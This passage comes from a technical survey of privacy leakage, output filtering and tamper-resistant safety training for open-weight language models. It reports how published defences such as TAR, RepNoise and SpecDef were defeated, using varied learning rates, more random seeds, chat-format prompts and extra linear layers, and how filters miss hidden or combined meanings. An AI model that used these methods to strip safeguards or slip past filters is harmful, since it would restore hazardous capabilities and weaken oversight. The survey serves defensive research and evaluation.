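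These results go further than the theorem because the leaked attributes are real. But comparing the leakage with the task gain is a little misleading. If 90% of people have the same label, even a perfect predictor has a gain of only 0.15 bits, so leakage can easily exceed the gain on a task with lopsided labels. The networks also released a whole layer, whereas a learner aiming for least privilege might release only a predicted label. The experiments show that ordinary representations reveal race and gender, and the theorem shows that every useful representation reveals something, but neither shows that every useful representation must reveal race or gender.

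Stadler and colleagues accept that data that does not satisfy their premise may allow a better tradeoff. They also suggest that one could protect a narrower class of attributes, such as those someone could identify efficiently, but point out that this would abandon the original promise to reveal nothing else. They respond to the complaint that the measure is too strict by arguing that it is already weaker than standard ones, because it averages over the population. *Local differential privacy*, for example, allows no output to be more than 2^ε times as likely under one input as under any other.

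They also claim that least privilege cannot preserve more usefulness than local differential privacy, but their argument does not establish this. They prove that local differential privacy with parameter ε guarantees least privilege with the same parameter, so Theorem 2 limits the usefulness of both. But one can still be more useful than the other within that limit. In the last row of the table, releasing X satisfies least privilege with γ = 1 and allows the label to be predicted correctly 90% of the time. Local differential privacy with ε = 1 forces the learner to flip X in a third of cases, which lowers that accuracy to 63%.

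When labels are uncertain, a learner cannot release something useful and also guarantee that the leakage of every other attribute stays within a smaller limit. A learner who can name the secret has more options. *Statistic Maximal Leakage* (2024) adapts the maximal leakage measure to a secret specified in advance. In its experiments, rounding the data protected that secret with less loss of usefulness than a method that guarded every attribute.

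### Facts from outside the release

The extractor may also know things that are in neither Z nor Y. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a statistical database should reveal nothing about a person that could not be learned without it. Dwork (2006) proved in *Differential Privacy* that no useful database can meet this standard.

In her example, exact heights are private, a database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities, and someone knows that the American radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact reveals little by itself, but combined with the published average it gives Gross's exact height, even if she is not in the database.

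The general argument uses the agreement bit from the first section, but now that bit comes from outside the release. Suppose Y is a fair bit that nobody could have predicted, and an extractor has learned whether a person's secret A agrees with Y. This does not help the extractor guess A until the release makes Y public.

Dwork's proof, written with Moni Naor, does this for secrets of any length. It treats the answers that make the database useful as a source of random bits and uses those bits as a key to encrypt the secret. The encrypted secret is the outside fact. Anyone who consults the database can work out the key, even if the published answers contain some noise. The proof requires that the answers be at least as unpredictable as the secret is long, even to someone who knows the secret, and that the release alone not give the secret away.

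Encryption can hide a message from everyone but its recipient because only the recipient has the key. A database cannot be protected this way because the person it is meant to inform may also be the extractor. An extractor may never come across the outside fact in Dwork's proof, because someone who knew both the data and the secret would have to construct it. The Terry Gross example is more worrying because people often know facts like that about each other.

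Dwork responded by changing the goal from preventing every inference to limiting the added risk a person takes on by joining a database. Differential privacy, which appeared earlier as a limit on the signals one person sends, started as a rule for databases. If two databases differ in one person's record, no set of outcomes may be more than e^ε times as likely with one as with the other. Someone may still learn Gross's height, but her decision to take part will have made almost no difference.

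Achieving this goal often requires only a small loss of accuracy. Adding or removing one person changes the number of people with a disease by at most 1, so it is enough to add random noise of average size 1/ε to the count before publishing it. With ε = 0.1, the published count is off by about 10 on average, which hardly matters in a study of 100,000 people, and adding or removing one person's record makes no outcome more than about 11% more likely.

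But the promise can be weak when records depend on each other. Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, recount an example by Kifer and Machanavajjhala in which one patient's data always match those of many others. If 1,000 other records match his, his condition changes the count by about 1,000, which noise of size 10 does not hide.

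Saeidian and colleagues argue that limits on what an extractor can infer are still possible despite Dwork's result. Suppose no output makes any value of X more than F times as likely as it was before. The extractor's best chance of guessing any attribute then rises by a factor of at most F, so an attribute cannot become certain if its most likely value had a probability below 1/F beforehand. For example, releasing one fair bit gives F = 2, so the chance of guessing any secret with 1,000 equally likely values rises from 0.1% to at most 0.2%.

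This complements Stadler and colleagues' theorem. Some attribute must leak, but the learner can keep every hard-to-guess attribute hard to guess. Easily guessed secrets get much less protection. Saeidian and colleagues count a secret as disclosed only when the extractor becomes certain of it, so with F = 1.98 a secret could go from 50% to 99% without counting as disclosed. They also do not count it as a breach when an accurate average reveals Gross's height, since someone who already knew the distribution of heights could have worked it out. This does little to protect Gross if the person who learned her height did not know the distribution.

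### What permitted answers reveal

An AI assistant can leak a secret without mentioning it. Suppose it is booking a hotel for a user with diabetes and asks for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. Each request is harmless, but the person who reads them may infer the illness. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured this *inferential leakage* in five current models. They gave each model a fictional user's history, including records that pointed to one of ten sensitive attributes, and had it answer routine messages about travel, meals and meetings. Another model then read only the reply and offered up to three guesses about the user.

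The table shows results for assistants instructed not to overshare. Huang and colleagues sampled five replies per case and counted a case as a leak if any reply revealed the attribute. They adjusted the inference rate by subtracting how often the reader named the attribute when the history contained no sign of it.

| Model | Reply named the attribute | Reader inferred the attribute | Replies that met the task's requirements |
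| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% | 94.8% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% | 90.2% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% | 96.2% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% | 94.8% |

An order for a kosher meal reveals something about religion however the assistant words it, so some leakage is fundamental. Huang and colleagues left out tasks that required such details, so the leakage in the table is avoidable in principle. More reasoning did not reliably reduce this leakage in GPT-6.1-Sol, and neither did removing the attribute's name from the records. Huang and colleagues suggest removing memories unnecessary for the task before the assistant starts writing.

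Trying to hide something can also give it away. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models had to write a story without revealing a secret word. The word never appeared, but another model that compared pairs of stories detected its influence up to 79% of the time, where chance is 50%. One model hiding "patience" wrote about a furious day trader wrecking furniture. Models with 3 or 8 billion parameters showed no leakage, while larger ones did.

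### Judging answers one at a time

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe several limits on the filters a provider might use to check each answer for harm before the user sees it. None of these limits depends on a cryptographic assumption. No algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour is acceptable. A filter that sees only an answer cannot rule out a hidden meaning that the recipient knows how to read. Answers that are individually acceptable can also combine into something unacceptable.

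These results describe worst cases. Glukhov and colleagues point out that the result about programs concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, and that attackers may not be able to find the cases that defeat a filter. An attacker who combines harmless answers also has to know how they fit together, which may be the hard part.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts or outputs from harmless ones. Their main proofs assume that time-lock puzzles exist, meaning puzzles that nobody can solve without a set amount of computation. Variants of the proofs assume one-way functions or public-key encryption instead. They concede that the models they construct may behave in contrived ways, so the theorem does not show that filters fail on any particular commercial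 model.

### The cost of limiting what answers reveal

The alternative is to judge a whole set of answers by what the recipient can infer from them. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, start with a forbidden question and its forbidden answers. If the recipient gives a forbidden answer probability p before the exchange and p′ afterwards, that answer contributes

p′ log₂ (p′/p)

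to the leakage. Growing more confident in a harmless answer does not count. In their experiments, replies that had passed a safety filter still made a weaker model more confident of the right answers to questions on hazardous subjects.

A defence is called *information censorship* if it keeps the expected leakage below a limit for any questions the recipient asks and any prior beliefs from a given set. If each reply leaks at most ε, then k replies leak at most kε plus a term for the dependence between them. That term is zero if, for example, the replies are independent given the recipient's prior beliefs.

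The provider can enforce the limit by giving the real reply with probability t and a blank otherwise. To keep each reply's leakage within ε, the provider sets t to ε divided by the leakage from the most revealing reply, capped at 1. This multiplies the average usefulness of a reply by t. Suppose the most revealing reply leaks 1 bit, and the provider wants 100 independent replies to leak at most 0.1 bits in total. Each may leak at most 0.001 bits, so the system can answer only one question in a thousand. Harmless users face the same restriction unless the provider can tell which questions are safe to exempt.

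A cleverer defence could do better, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit for every defence of this kind. A harmless user can learn at most ε plus two other quantities from a reply. The first is how uncertain the answer to the user's question would remain to someone who knew the answer to the forbidden question. The second is how much the reply reveals about harmless answers to the forbidden question. If the two questions are unrelated, the limit hardly matters. If they have nearly the same answer and that answer is forbidden, the harmless user can learn little more than ε. The privacy funnel bound in the previous section has the same form.

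The guarantee also depends on the provider's list of forbidden questions and its assumptions about what recipients already believe. The guarantee does not cover dangerous questions missing from the list.

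## Training a model against an attacker who can retrain it

A provider can enforce information censorship only while it runs the model. Censorship is of little use against an extractor who holds the weights and can retrain them, so the learner has to consider the resources extraction would require instead.

### Why cost replaces information

Mutual information can measure how much a release reveals about a shopper's age because age varies among shoppers. A compound's melting point is fixed, so it has zero entropy and zero mutual information with any model's weights, even if the model always states it correctly.

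We can get a more sensible figure for how much information a model supplies by choosing a prior over possible worlds. If a reader thinks four melting points for a compound are equally likely, a model that gives the right one supplies 2 bits. If the reader has already looked it up in a handbook, the same answer supplies 0 bits. The figure therefore depends as much on what the reader already knew as on the model. The learner can delete the melting point from the weights, but the extractor can put it back by training the model on the handbook.

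The learner can make a capability harder to recover. *Recovery cost* is the data, computation and skill an extractor needs to restore a capability to a stated level. C(θ) is the recovery cost from released weights θ, and C₀ is the cost of the outside option. A sensible extractor takes whichever route has the lower cost, so the learner gains nothing by raising C(θ) above C₀.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, use this reasoning to limit the attacks they consider. They assume that an attacker will not use a significant fraction of the model's original training computation, because with that much it could train its own model without safeguards. If a rival has already published a comparable model, the attacker's outside option may require much less computation than training a new one.

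### The learner's bilevel problem

Let R(θ) be the weights the extractor reaches from θ by the best retraining it can afford with a budget B. Let H be how often a model complies with harmful requests, and U how useful it is. The learner's problem is

minimise H(R(θ)) over θ, subject to U(θ) ≥ u

The learner measures usefulness before the attack and harm, H, after it. If H stays low after an attack with budget B, the attacker needs more than B to recover the capability, but may need less than 2B.

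The extractor also needs the model to remain capable, since a model that agrees to everything but can no longer write a coherent answer is useless to it. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen defences into two groups on this basis. Some are meant to make harmful training ineffective, while others let it work but are meant to make it ruin the model's other abilities.

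To solve the problem by gradient descent, the learner has to know how a small change in θ affects the weights the extractor ends up with. Suppose the model has a single weight w, and the extractor's loss is m(w − a)²/2, where a is the value it would like w to have. Each gradient step of size η multiplies the distance from a by 1 − ηm, so after T steps

w_T = a + (1 − ηm)^T (w − a)

If the learner moves w by one unit, the weight after T attack steps moves by only (1 − ηm)^T. With ηm = 0.01, an attack of 64 steps leaves 53% of the distance the learner put between w and a, and 500 steps leave less than 1%.

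In a language model with billions of weights, this factor becomes a product of T enormous matrices that depend on the curvature of the extractor's loss at each step. Calculating the product exactly requires too much compute, so every defence in this section uses a method that requires less.

### Differentiating an auditor's best response

An exact method is available when the follower's problem is small and convex. *Adversarial Machine Unlearning* (Di, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applies it to machine unlearning, the removal of particular records' influence from a trained model, for example after a user asks a company to delete her data.

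Their game has an unlearner, who edits the model and moves first, and an auditor. The auditor queries the edited model with the forgotten records and with records the model has never trained on. It then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart from the model's outputs. The unlearner minimises

loss on the retained data + α × auditor's success

The auditor uses a linear support vector machine, whose training problem is convex. Its best response v therefore satisfies a set of optimality conditions f(D, v) = 0, where D stands for the outputs it trained on. These conditions must still hold after a small change in D, which gives

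dv/dD = −(∂f/∂v)⁻¹ ∂f/∂D

This method, *implicit differentiation*, computes how D affects the auditor's classifier without following the classifier's training step by step. (The paper writes the two derivatives the other way round.)

Di and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, by making a model forget a random tenth of its training data. The auditor correctly distinguished forgotten photographs from unseen ones 52.0% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a model retrained from scratch without the forgotten photographs and 52.2% to 55.9% for models produced by eight earlier methods. Unlearning took about a tenth as long as retraining, but the resulting model was 89.4% accurate on new photographs, compared with 92.9% for the retrained model.

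Some trace of the forgotten data remained. The edited model was four percentage points more accurate on the forgotten photographs than on new ones, while the difference for the retrained model was less than one point.

The auditor's success can also be misleading. When the unlearner had to forget a whole class of photographs, the auditor was right more than 99% of the time even against a model that had never trained on that class, because photographs of one class look different from a mixed set.

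A particular record might or might not have been in the training set, so information measures still make sense in this game. The auditor also sees only outputs and cannot retrain anything. In Liu, Zhu and colleagues' *Game-Theoretic Machine Unlearning* (2024), both players are parts of the defender's own algorithm, one responsible for removing the data and the other for privacy, so the follower is not an opponent.

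Implicit differentiation does not extend easily to retraining attacks. It requires inverting a matrix, which takes time proportional to the cube of the size of the follower's problem and is infeasible for billions of weights. The method also assumes that the follower has reached an optimum, but an attacker may stop after a few hundred steps.

### Simulating the attack

TAR, a method by Tamirisa and colleagues, simulates the extractor's training. At each step of its own training, the learner copies the model, attacks the copies with 64 steps of harmful training, and measures how unsafe they have become. It then updates the original weights as if the attack had added a fixed displacement to them. In the one-weight example, this approximation replaces the factor (1 − ηm)^T with 1.

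If the model has only one weight, the learner still moves it in the right direction but overestimates how much of the change will remain after the attack. With many weights, the direction can also be wrong, because the attack cancels some changes faster than others.

The learner minimises

λ₁ × average loss after a simulated attack + λ₂ × loss of usefulness

TAR's objective averages over a set of attacks that the learner has chosen. A minimax learner would train against the worst attack instead, so TAR can do well on its own objective while leaving one attack that always works.

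The choice of loss also matters. When the learner tried to maximise the attacker's loss, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply during the first few steps, and the attacker quickly recovered. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore maximised the entropy of the attacked model's predictions, much as Roy and Boddeti had done for encoders. The simulated attacker then failed throughout its 64 steps.

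The tests of TAR used Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge related to weapons. The undefended model answered 70.5% of the biosecurity questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Across 26 retraining attacks, most of them 500 steps long, the model defended with TAR averaged 35.2% after the attack, while models with four other defences averaged between 61% and 66%.

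This protection reduced accuracy on general knowledge questions from 67.3% to 54.7% before any attack. TAR was also less reliable against attacks that trained only a small number of added weights, and against some learning rates not included in its training.

### Generating the attack

*AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2025) replaces the simulated training with a second neural network, a *hypernetwork*, that produces an attack in one pass. The hypernetwork reads the model's internal activations on a harmful prompt and outputs a *low-rank patch*, a pair of thin matrices whose product it adds to one of the model's weight matrices. In alternating steps, the hypernetwork trains to make the patched model prefer a harmful answer to a safe one, and the learner trains the model to prefer the safe answer despite the patch. The learner separately trains the model without a patch to keep it useful.

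TAR runs a real attack and approximates its gradient, while AntiDote can compute exact gradients, but only for a substitute attack. The substitute can tailor a patch to each prompt, which makes it stronger in that respect than a real attacker, whose retrained weights have to work for all prompts. It is weaker in that it has fewer numbers to adjust. A rank-16 patch for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 131,000, and the full matrix has 16.8 million. AntiDote defines its problem for an attacker with no limit on method or budget, but its training covers only attacks that the hypernetwork can generate.

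After retraining on data that was one-fifth harmful, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers 5.9% of the time with AntiDote and 38.1% with ordinary safety tuning. Booster, an earlier defence that simulates a single harmful step, did nearly as well at 8.8%. This makes AntiDote's result less reassuring, because Booster has done badly in other researchers' tests, including the two described below.

### Reusing a long attack

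A simulated attack of a few hundred steps would be closer to what an extractor does, but running a new one before every training step is very slow. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which runs one long attack and uses the result many times. In the main experiments, the learner repeats these steps for 15 rounds:

1. Copy the current weights θ and train the copy on harmful examples for 300 steps.
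2. Subtract θ from the copy's new weights. The difference is the *attack vector* δ.
3. Train θ for 1,000 steps to give safe answers, keeping δ fixed, by minimising αL(θ + δ) + (1 − α)L(θ).

L is the loss on safe answers to harmful prompts, so the two terms measure safety after and before the attack. The main experiments give them equal weight (α = 0.5). With α = 1, training was unstable and the model sometimes became incoherent. The 15 rounds need 4,500 attack steps, whereas running a new attack before each of the 15,000 defence steps would need 4.5 million.

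The paper bounds the error that these shortcuts introduce. Let σ be the distance between the gradient the learner uses and the true gradient of the loss after the attack, divided by the length of the true gradient. If σ is below 1, a small enough step still reduces the true loss. Suppose the real attack takes T steps, the simulated one takes T′ ≤ T, and both use plain gradient descent with the same data and step size η. Then

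σ ≤ η [ M₋T + M₊G(T − T′) ] + terms of order η²

M₋ and M₊ limit how quickly the gradients of the harmful and safe losses can change, and G limits the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one along the final part of the attack.

The first term is the error from treating the attack as a fixed displacement. In the one-weight example, this error is exactly (1 − ηm)^(−T) − 1, or about ηmT when ηmT is small. A longer simulated attack does not reduce it. The second term comes from the difference in length and disappears when T′ = T. In that case, reusing the same attack vector for k steps adds only about η²M₋M₊Tk.

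With η = 0.00001, M₋ = M₊ = 10, G = 1 and T = 2,000, the leading terms add up to 0.37 for a 300-step simulated attack and 0.20 for a full-length one. Reusing the full-length attack for 1,000 steps adds 0.02. These constants are illustrative, and much larger ones would make the bound useless.

The bound explains PATCHER's experiments only loosely. Lengthening the simulated attack from 50 to 300 steps reduces the gap in length to a 2,000-step attack by only 13%, but it greatly improved robustness. Simulating even longer attacks helped little, although the bound keeps falling. The paper's suggested explanation is that the extractor's data differs from the learner's, so the real and simulated attacks diverge. The theorem assumes that both use the same data and plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

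Reusing attack vectors also weakened the defense. When the learner kept each vector for 200, 500 and 1,000 steps, the attack later succeeded on 8.8%, 11.0% and 18.2% of test prompts, respectively.

### A best response outside the training set

The main tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. The extractor retrained all of the model's weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 mathematics problems. Another model then judged the attacked model's answers to harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. The table shows how often the attacked model fully complied for each source of harmful examples.

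| Defence | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Toxic-DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary safety tuning | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
| TAR, refusal version | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% |

PATCHER's simulated attacks also used BeaverTails, though with different examples, so its attack success rate of 18.2% applies to an extractor who trains on the kind of data the learner expected. An extractor who can choose among the three datasets will choose Toxic-DPO, so PATCHER's result by the minimax standard is 71.4%. The extractor's best response is outside the class of attacks the learner trained against, as it was when Ravfogel and colleagues changed their extractor's kernel.

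PATCHER gave some protection against Toxic-DPO. On two other sets of harmful requests, the attack succeeded 15.7% and 57.3% of the time, compared with 25.2% and 71.1% after ordinary safety tuning. But changing the optimiser or the training loss could also raise the extractor's success above 40%, and a higher learning rate weakened the defence.

The size of PATCHER's advantage depends on which model judges the answers. After the BeaverTails attack, the average success rate across the three sets of requests was 59% lower for PATCHER than for ordinary safety tuning when scored by the main judge, but only 22% to 27% lower when scored by four other judge models. PATCHER still ranked first with every judge, but the gap between 18.2% and 56.0% probably overstates its lead.

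The table's figures for TAR are for the version that trains a model to refuse requests, so they provide little evidence about the version that restricts knowledge. The refusal version was the weaker of the two in Tamirisa and colleagues' own tests, where it reduced average attack success only from 72.5% to 63.9%.

### Letting the attack run longer

An extractor can also use the same data and method but train for longer. Zloczower and colleagues argue that all fifteen defences in their survey assume a limited attacker, such as one who makes a bounded change to the weights or trains for only a few steps. A real attacker doesn't have to stay within those limits once the model is released.

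They tested six of the defences, including Booster, on four models at three learning rates. In each of the 72 runs, they trained on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes and recorded harmfulness and general ability along the way. The resulting *cost curves* are more informative than a single result because they show how harmful and how capable the extractor's model is after each amount of training.

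Harmfulness rose between release and the end of all 72 runs, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model reached 0.528.

Harmfulness increased in all 72 cases, but the smallest increase was only 0.02. One defence, VAA, kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout on a model called Zephyr, though the defended model was less capable than the undefended one from the start. On another model, the attack on VAA raised harmfulness but reduced general ability to about the level of guessing, so the extractor gained little.

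The study did not include TAR, AntiDote or PATCHER. In its own tests, PATCHER stayed ahead of other defences as the extractor took more attack steps on a fixed amount of data, but it weakened as the extractor used more examples.

### How evaluations mislead

The original evaluation of TAR covered 28 attacks and claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of retraining. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of those attacks on the released model with the original code, using five random seeds for each. The published results fell within the range of these runs. But the most successful run of each attack raised accuracy on the biosecurity questions above 60%, close to that of the undefended model. A later version of the TAR paper, which cites this critique, claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

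Random seeds matter because an extractor can try several times and keep the best result. An attack that works one time in five has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. RepNoise is a defence that pushes a model's representations of harmful text towards random noise. Its original tests presented the training data in a fixed order, so they had no randomness. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the data, some runs made the defended model about as harmful as the undefended one.

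They also found that some attacks on TAR had failed because the gradients in the first few steps were so large that they seemed to destabilize training. An attacker who began with smaller steps avoided this and recovered most of the knowledge every time. TAR had made one way of training unstable, which makes recovery harder only for an extractor who doesn't notice the instability in the loss curve.

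Averaging across attacks hides failures of this kind. If 25 attacks leave accuracy at 25% and one raises it to 70%, the average is 26.7%. That is the accuracy an extractor would get, on average, by picking an attack at random. Of the 28 attacks in TAR's original biosecurity evaluation, 20 were variations on the same training method and dataset.

The format of the test can also mislead. An early version of the TAR model scored at chance on the standard multiple-choice prompt. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full replies, it scored above 45% without any retraining. The next version fixed this problem but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions. More generally, attacks that require no retraining can also defeat defences designed to resist retraining.

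Qi and colleagues suggest that developers make narrower claims, as manufacturers of safes do. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A learner could similarly state which training methods and budgets a model resists, and test the model against the strongest attack within those limits. Such a claim would be useful, although someone retraining a model at home, unlike a burglar, doesn't have to worry about being caught.

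### Suppressed or removed

A model may fail a test because it no longer has the knowledge, or because something stops it from using knowledge it still has. Qi and colleagues propose distinguishing these cases by retraining the model on data that contains nothing about the restricted subject. If the capability returns, the extractor cannot have taught it to the model, so the model must already have had the knowledge.

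Both defences failed this test. Training a RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples restored much of its tendency to answer harmful questions. A TAR model recovered most of its accuracy on the biosecurity questions after training on its *retain set*, the text whose contents the learner wanted it to keep. The evidence that TAR failed is slightly weaker, since harmless biology text may teach some of the background that the questions test. Still, it is hard to see how that text could have restored so much accuracy if TAR had removed the knowledge.

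As with any failed extraction, a model that does not recover may still have the knowledge, because the extractor may have picked the wrong harmless data.

The data an extractor needs depends on whether the learner has removed hazardous knowledge from the model or only suppressed it. If the knowledge is gone, the extractor has to teach it again using hazardous text, which may be scarce or hard to recognise. If it is only suppressed, training on a few harmless examples may be enough to restore it.

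## Limits on making recovery expensive

The strongest evidence that a model has lost knowledge would be that nobody can tell it apart from a model that never trained on the material. Cryptographers hold encryption to a similar standard, in which an attacker must not be able to tell which of two messages an encrypted text contains. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to define machine unlearning.

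### Telling an edited model from a clean one

The definition takes the form of a game:

1. The extractor chooses a training set. The learner trains a model on it and hands the model over.
2. The extractor chooses which records the model should forget.
3. The learner produces two models, an edited version of the original and a control trained from scratch without those records.
4. The learner presents the two models in random order, and the extractor guesses which is the edited one.

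An unlearning method achieves *computational unlearning* if no efficient extractor can win this game noticeably more than half the time. The extractor sees both models' weights in the white-box version and can only query the models in the black-box version. Brimhall and colleagues also require the resulting model to stay useful, because a learner could otherwise pass by replacing every model with random weights.

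One simple method, the nearest-neighbour classifier, meets this standard. It stores its training examples and labels a new case by looking up the most similar ones, so deleting a record leaves exactly the same model as if the record had never been included.

Neural networks are harder because their training involves random choices, so retraining gives a different model each time. Brimhall and colleagues prove that no deterministic unlearning method can pass the game for such a network. The extractor has the original model and knows the method, so it can run the method and see which candidate matches the result. If the control coincides with the edited model with probability at most p, the extractor wins with probability at least 1 − p/2. For a neural network, p is practically zero. Brimhall and colleagues also prove that if training is deterministic, unlearning must reproduce the retrained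 model exactly.

This rules out several published methods, but it is weak evidence about whether an extractor could recover the forgotten data. If the learner unlearns by retraining from scratch with a published random seed, the new model contains nothing from the deleted records. The method still fails, because the extractor can repeat the calculation and recognise the result. The extractor in this game also has the original model, which still contains everything the learner wanted to remove. Failing the game is therefore weak evidence that anything is recoverable, although passing it would be strong evidence of removal. Brimhall and colleagues accept that real attackers may know less, and suggest a version without the original model as future work.

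The other impossibility result concerns differential privacy. Suppose the learner leaves the model unchanged and adds fresh noise to every answer. The noise has to hide the removal of whatever records the extractor picks, and the extractor may pick all of them. The model's answers must then look like those of an untrained model, which makes the model useless. The result applies only to noise added to answers, against an extractor who can ask a very large number of questions. Methods that add noise during training might still work.

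In experiments on small image classifiers, the extractor could test for the edited model without rerunning anything. One test compared each candidate's predictions on the forgotten photographs with the original model's, because edited models tended to stay closer to the original than the controls did. Another was a *membership inference attack*, a method for guessing whether a model was trained on a given record. Several unlearning methods lowered the score on this attack so much that the edited model stood out from one that had never seen the photographs. Across four methods, the extractor identified the edited model more than 60% of the time, however many photographs it had asked the learner to remove. It was always right when the learner had to remove a whole class.

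Many earlier evaluations used weaker extractors. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) studied a game in which the extractor sees one record and guesses whether the model has forgotten it or never trained on it. The usual test applies a single rule to every record, as Di and colleagues' auditor did. Extractors that built a separate rule for each record were much more successful on both image and language models. With two of the leading unlearning methods, removing some records also increased leakage for more than half of the records that stayed in the training set.

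### Curvature and the speed of retraining

A learner who cannot make an edited model indistinguishable from a clean one might still make retraining too slow to be worthwhile. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies how much a learner can slow retraining.

The speed of retraining depends on the *curvature* of the extractor's loss, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights change. In the one-weight example from the previous section, each step of size η multiplies the distance from the target by 1 − ηm, where m is the curvature. If η is above 2/m, the weight overshoots the target by more each time and training diverges. In a model with many weights, a single direction of high curvature can therefore force the extractor to take small steps in every direction.

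The learner can create such a direction without changing what the model does. Suppose part of a model multiplies its input by 1, and the learner replaces this with two multiplications, first by 1,000 and then by 0.001. The output is the same, but any change to the second weight now has 1,000 times the effect on the output. With an input of 1 and a loss equal to half the squared error, the curvature for that weight is 1,000², or one million, so the extractor must keep η below 0.000002. At η = 0.000001, another weight with a curvature of 1 takes about 693,000 steps to get halfway to its target, which it could have done in one step before the edit.

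In a real network the weights form matrices, and the largest *singular value* of a matrix, σ₁, is the most it can stretch any vector. Rosati and colleagues show that parts of the table of second derivatives, which describes the loss's curvature, are products of three matrices A, B and C, where B is one of the network's weight matrices. This gives a lower bound:

largest curvature ≥ σ(A) × σ₁(B) × σ(C) × cos θ₁ × cos θ₂

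A and C depend on the data and the rest of the network, and σ(A) and σ(C) are a singular value of each. The angles measure how closely the direction that B stretches most lines up with A and C. If the other factors are nonzero, the learner can raise the curvature without limit by increasing σ₁(B). If a cosine is zero, the bound gives no guarantee, so the learner may need to edit several layers or several directions in each.

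The SpecDef method multiplies the largest singular values of a few layers by a factor α and adds layers that cancel the effect on the output. Even with α at one billion, scores on general benchmarks changed by at most one point. The edit takes less than 15 seconds on a model with 20 billion parameters.

However, high curvature does not slow every attacker. In the example above, the weight with a curvature of one million reaches its target in one step at a step size of 0.000001. The others are slow only because they must use the same step size. An optimiser that adjusts its steps to the curvature might therefore avoid the problem, but the three that Rosati and colleagues tried all failed at multipliers of 100,000 or less.

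### How many steps each defence adds

Rosati and colleagues also measured how quickly an extractor could restore hazardous biology knowledge to models with different defences. They retrained each model until it answered more than 60% of the WMDP biosecurity questions correctly or broke down. The table gives the average number of training steps at three learning rates, which set the size of each step. "Over 510" means the model had not passed 60% after 510 steps.

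| Model | Accuracy at the start | Steps at 0.000001 | Steps at 0.00001 | Steps at 0.00003 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defence | 48% | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM (an unlearning method) | 20% | 120 | 23 | 20 |
| RepNoise | 33% | over 510 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 29% | over 510 | 66 | 66 |
| Model trained on filtered data | 41% | no result | over 510 | 126 |
| ELM plus SpecDef, α = 10,000 | 20% | broke down at 10 | broke down at 10 | broke down at 10 |

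TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks, protects much better at some learning rates than at others, and the extractor chooses the rate. At the lowest rate, accuracy rose only from 29% to 31% after 510 steps, so a learner who tested only that rate would conclude that TAR works very well. At a rate of 0.00001, the extractor needed 66 steps to recover the capability, compared with 20 for the undefended model. RepNoise added only ten steps at that rate.

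The filtered model took longest to recover of those the extractor could still train. At the highest rate it took 126 steps, about twice as many as TAR. But the comparison is not like for like, because the filtered model comes from O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* and has a different base from the other models in the table. Even the unfiltered version of that base barely learns at rates below 0.00001, so the result at 0.00001 may be partly due to the base model as well as the filtering. O'Brien and colleagues also stopped training their models at about 50% on these questions, so to pass 60% the filtered model had to learn more than its unfiltered counterpart had learned.

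SpecDef was the only defence that stopped the extractor at every rate, because retraining ruined the model within ten steps. But when the extractor instead retrained Llama to comply with harmful requests, some runs still succeeded with a multiplier (α) of 10,000, and only a multiplier of one million stopped them all.

### What an informed attacker can undo

In these tests, the extractors retrained the model without altering it first. Rosati and colleagues also prove two theorems about extractors who understand the defence, and these results are much less encouraging for the learner.

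The first shows how the learner can slow retraining without limit while leaving the model's outputs essentially unchanged. It assumes that inputs are bounded and that the parts of the network between the weight matrices, such as activation functions, do not greatly amplify signals or their slopes. Every second derivative is built from the inputs, the weight matrices and the slopes of those other parts, so under these assumptions only the weights can make the curvature arbitrarily large. Any edit that slows retraining this way must therefore change the weight matrices, as SpecDef does.

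The second theorem bounds the cost of undoing such an edit. Let M be the largest singular value in a network with n weight matrices. An extractor who adds at most (k − 1)n linear layers can reduce the largest singular value to

M^(1/k)

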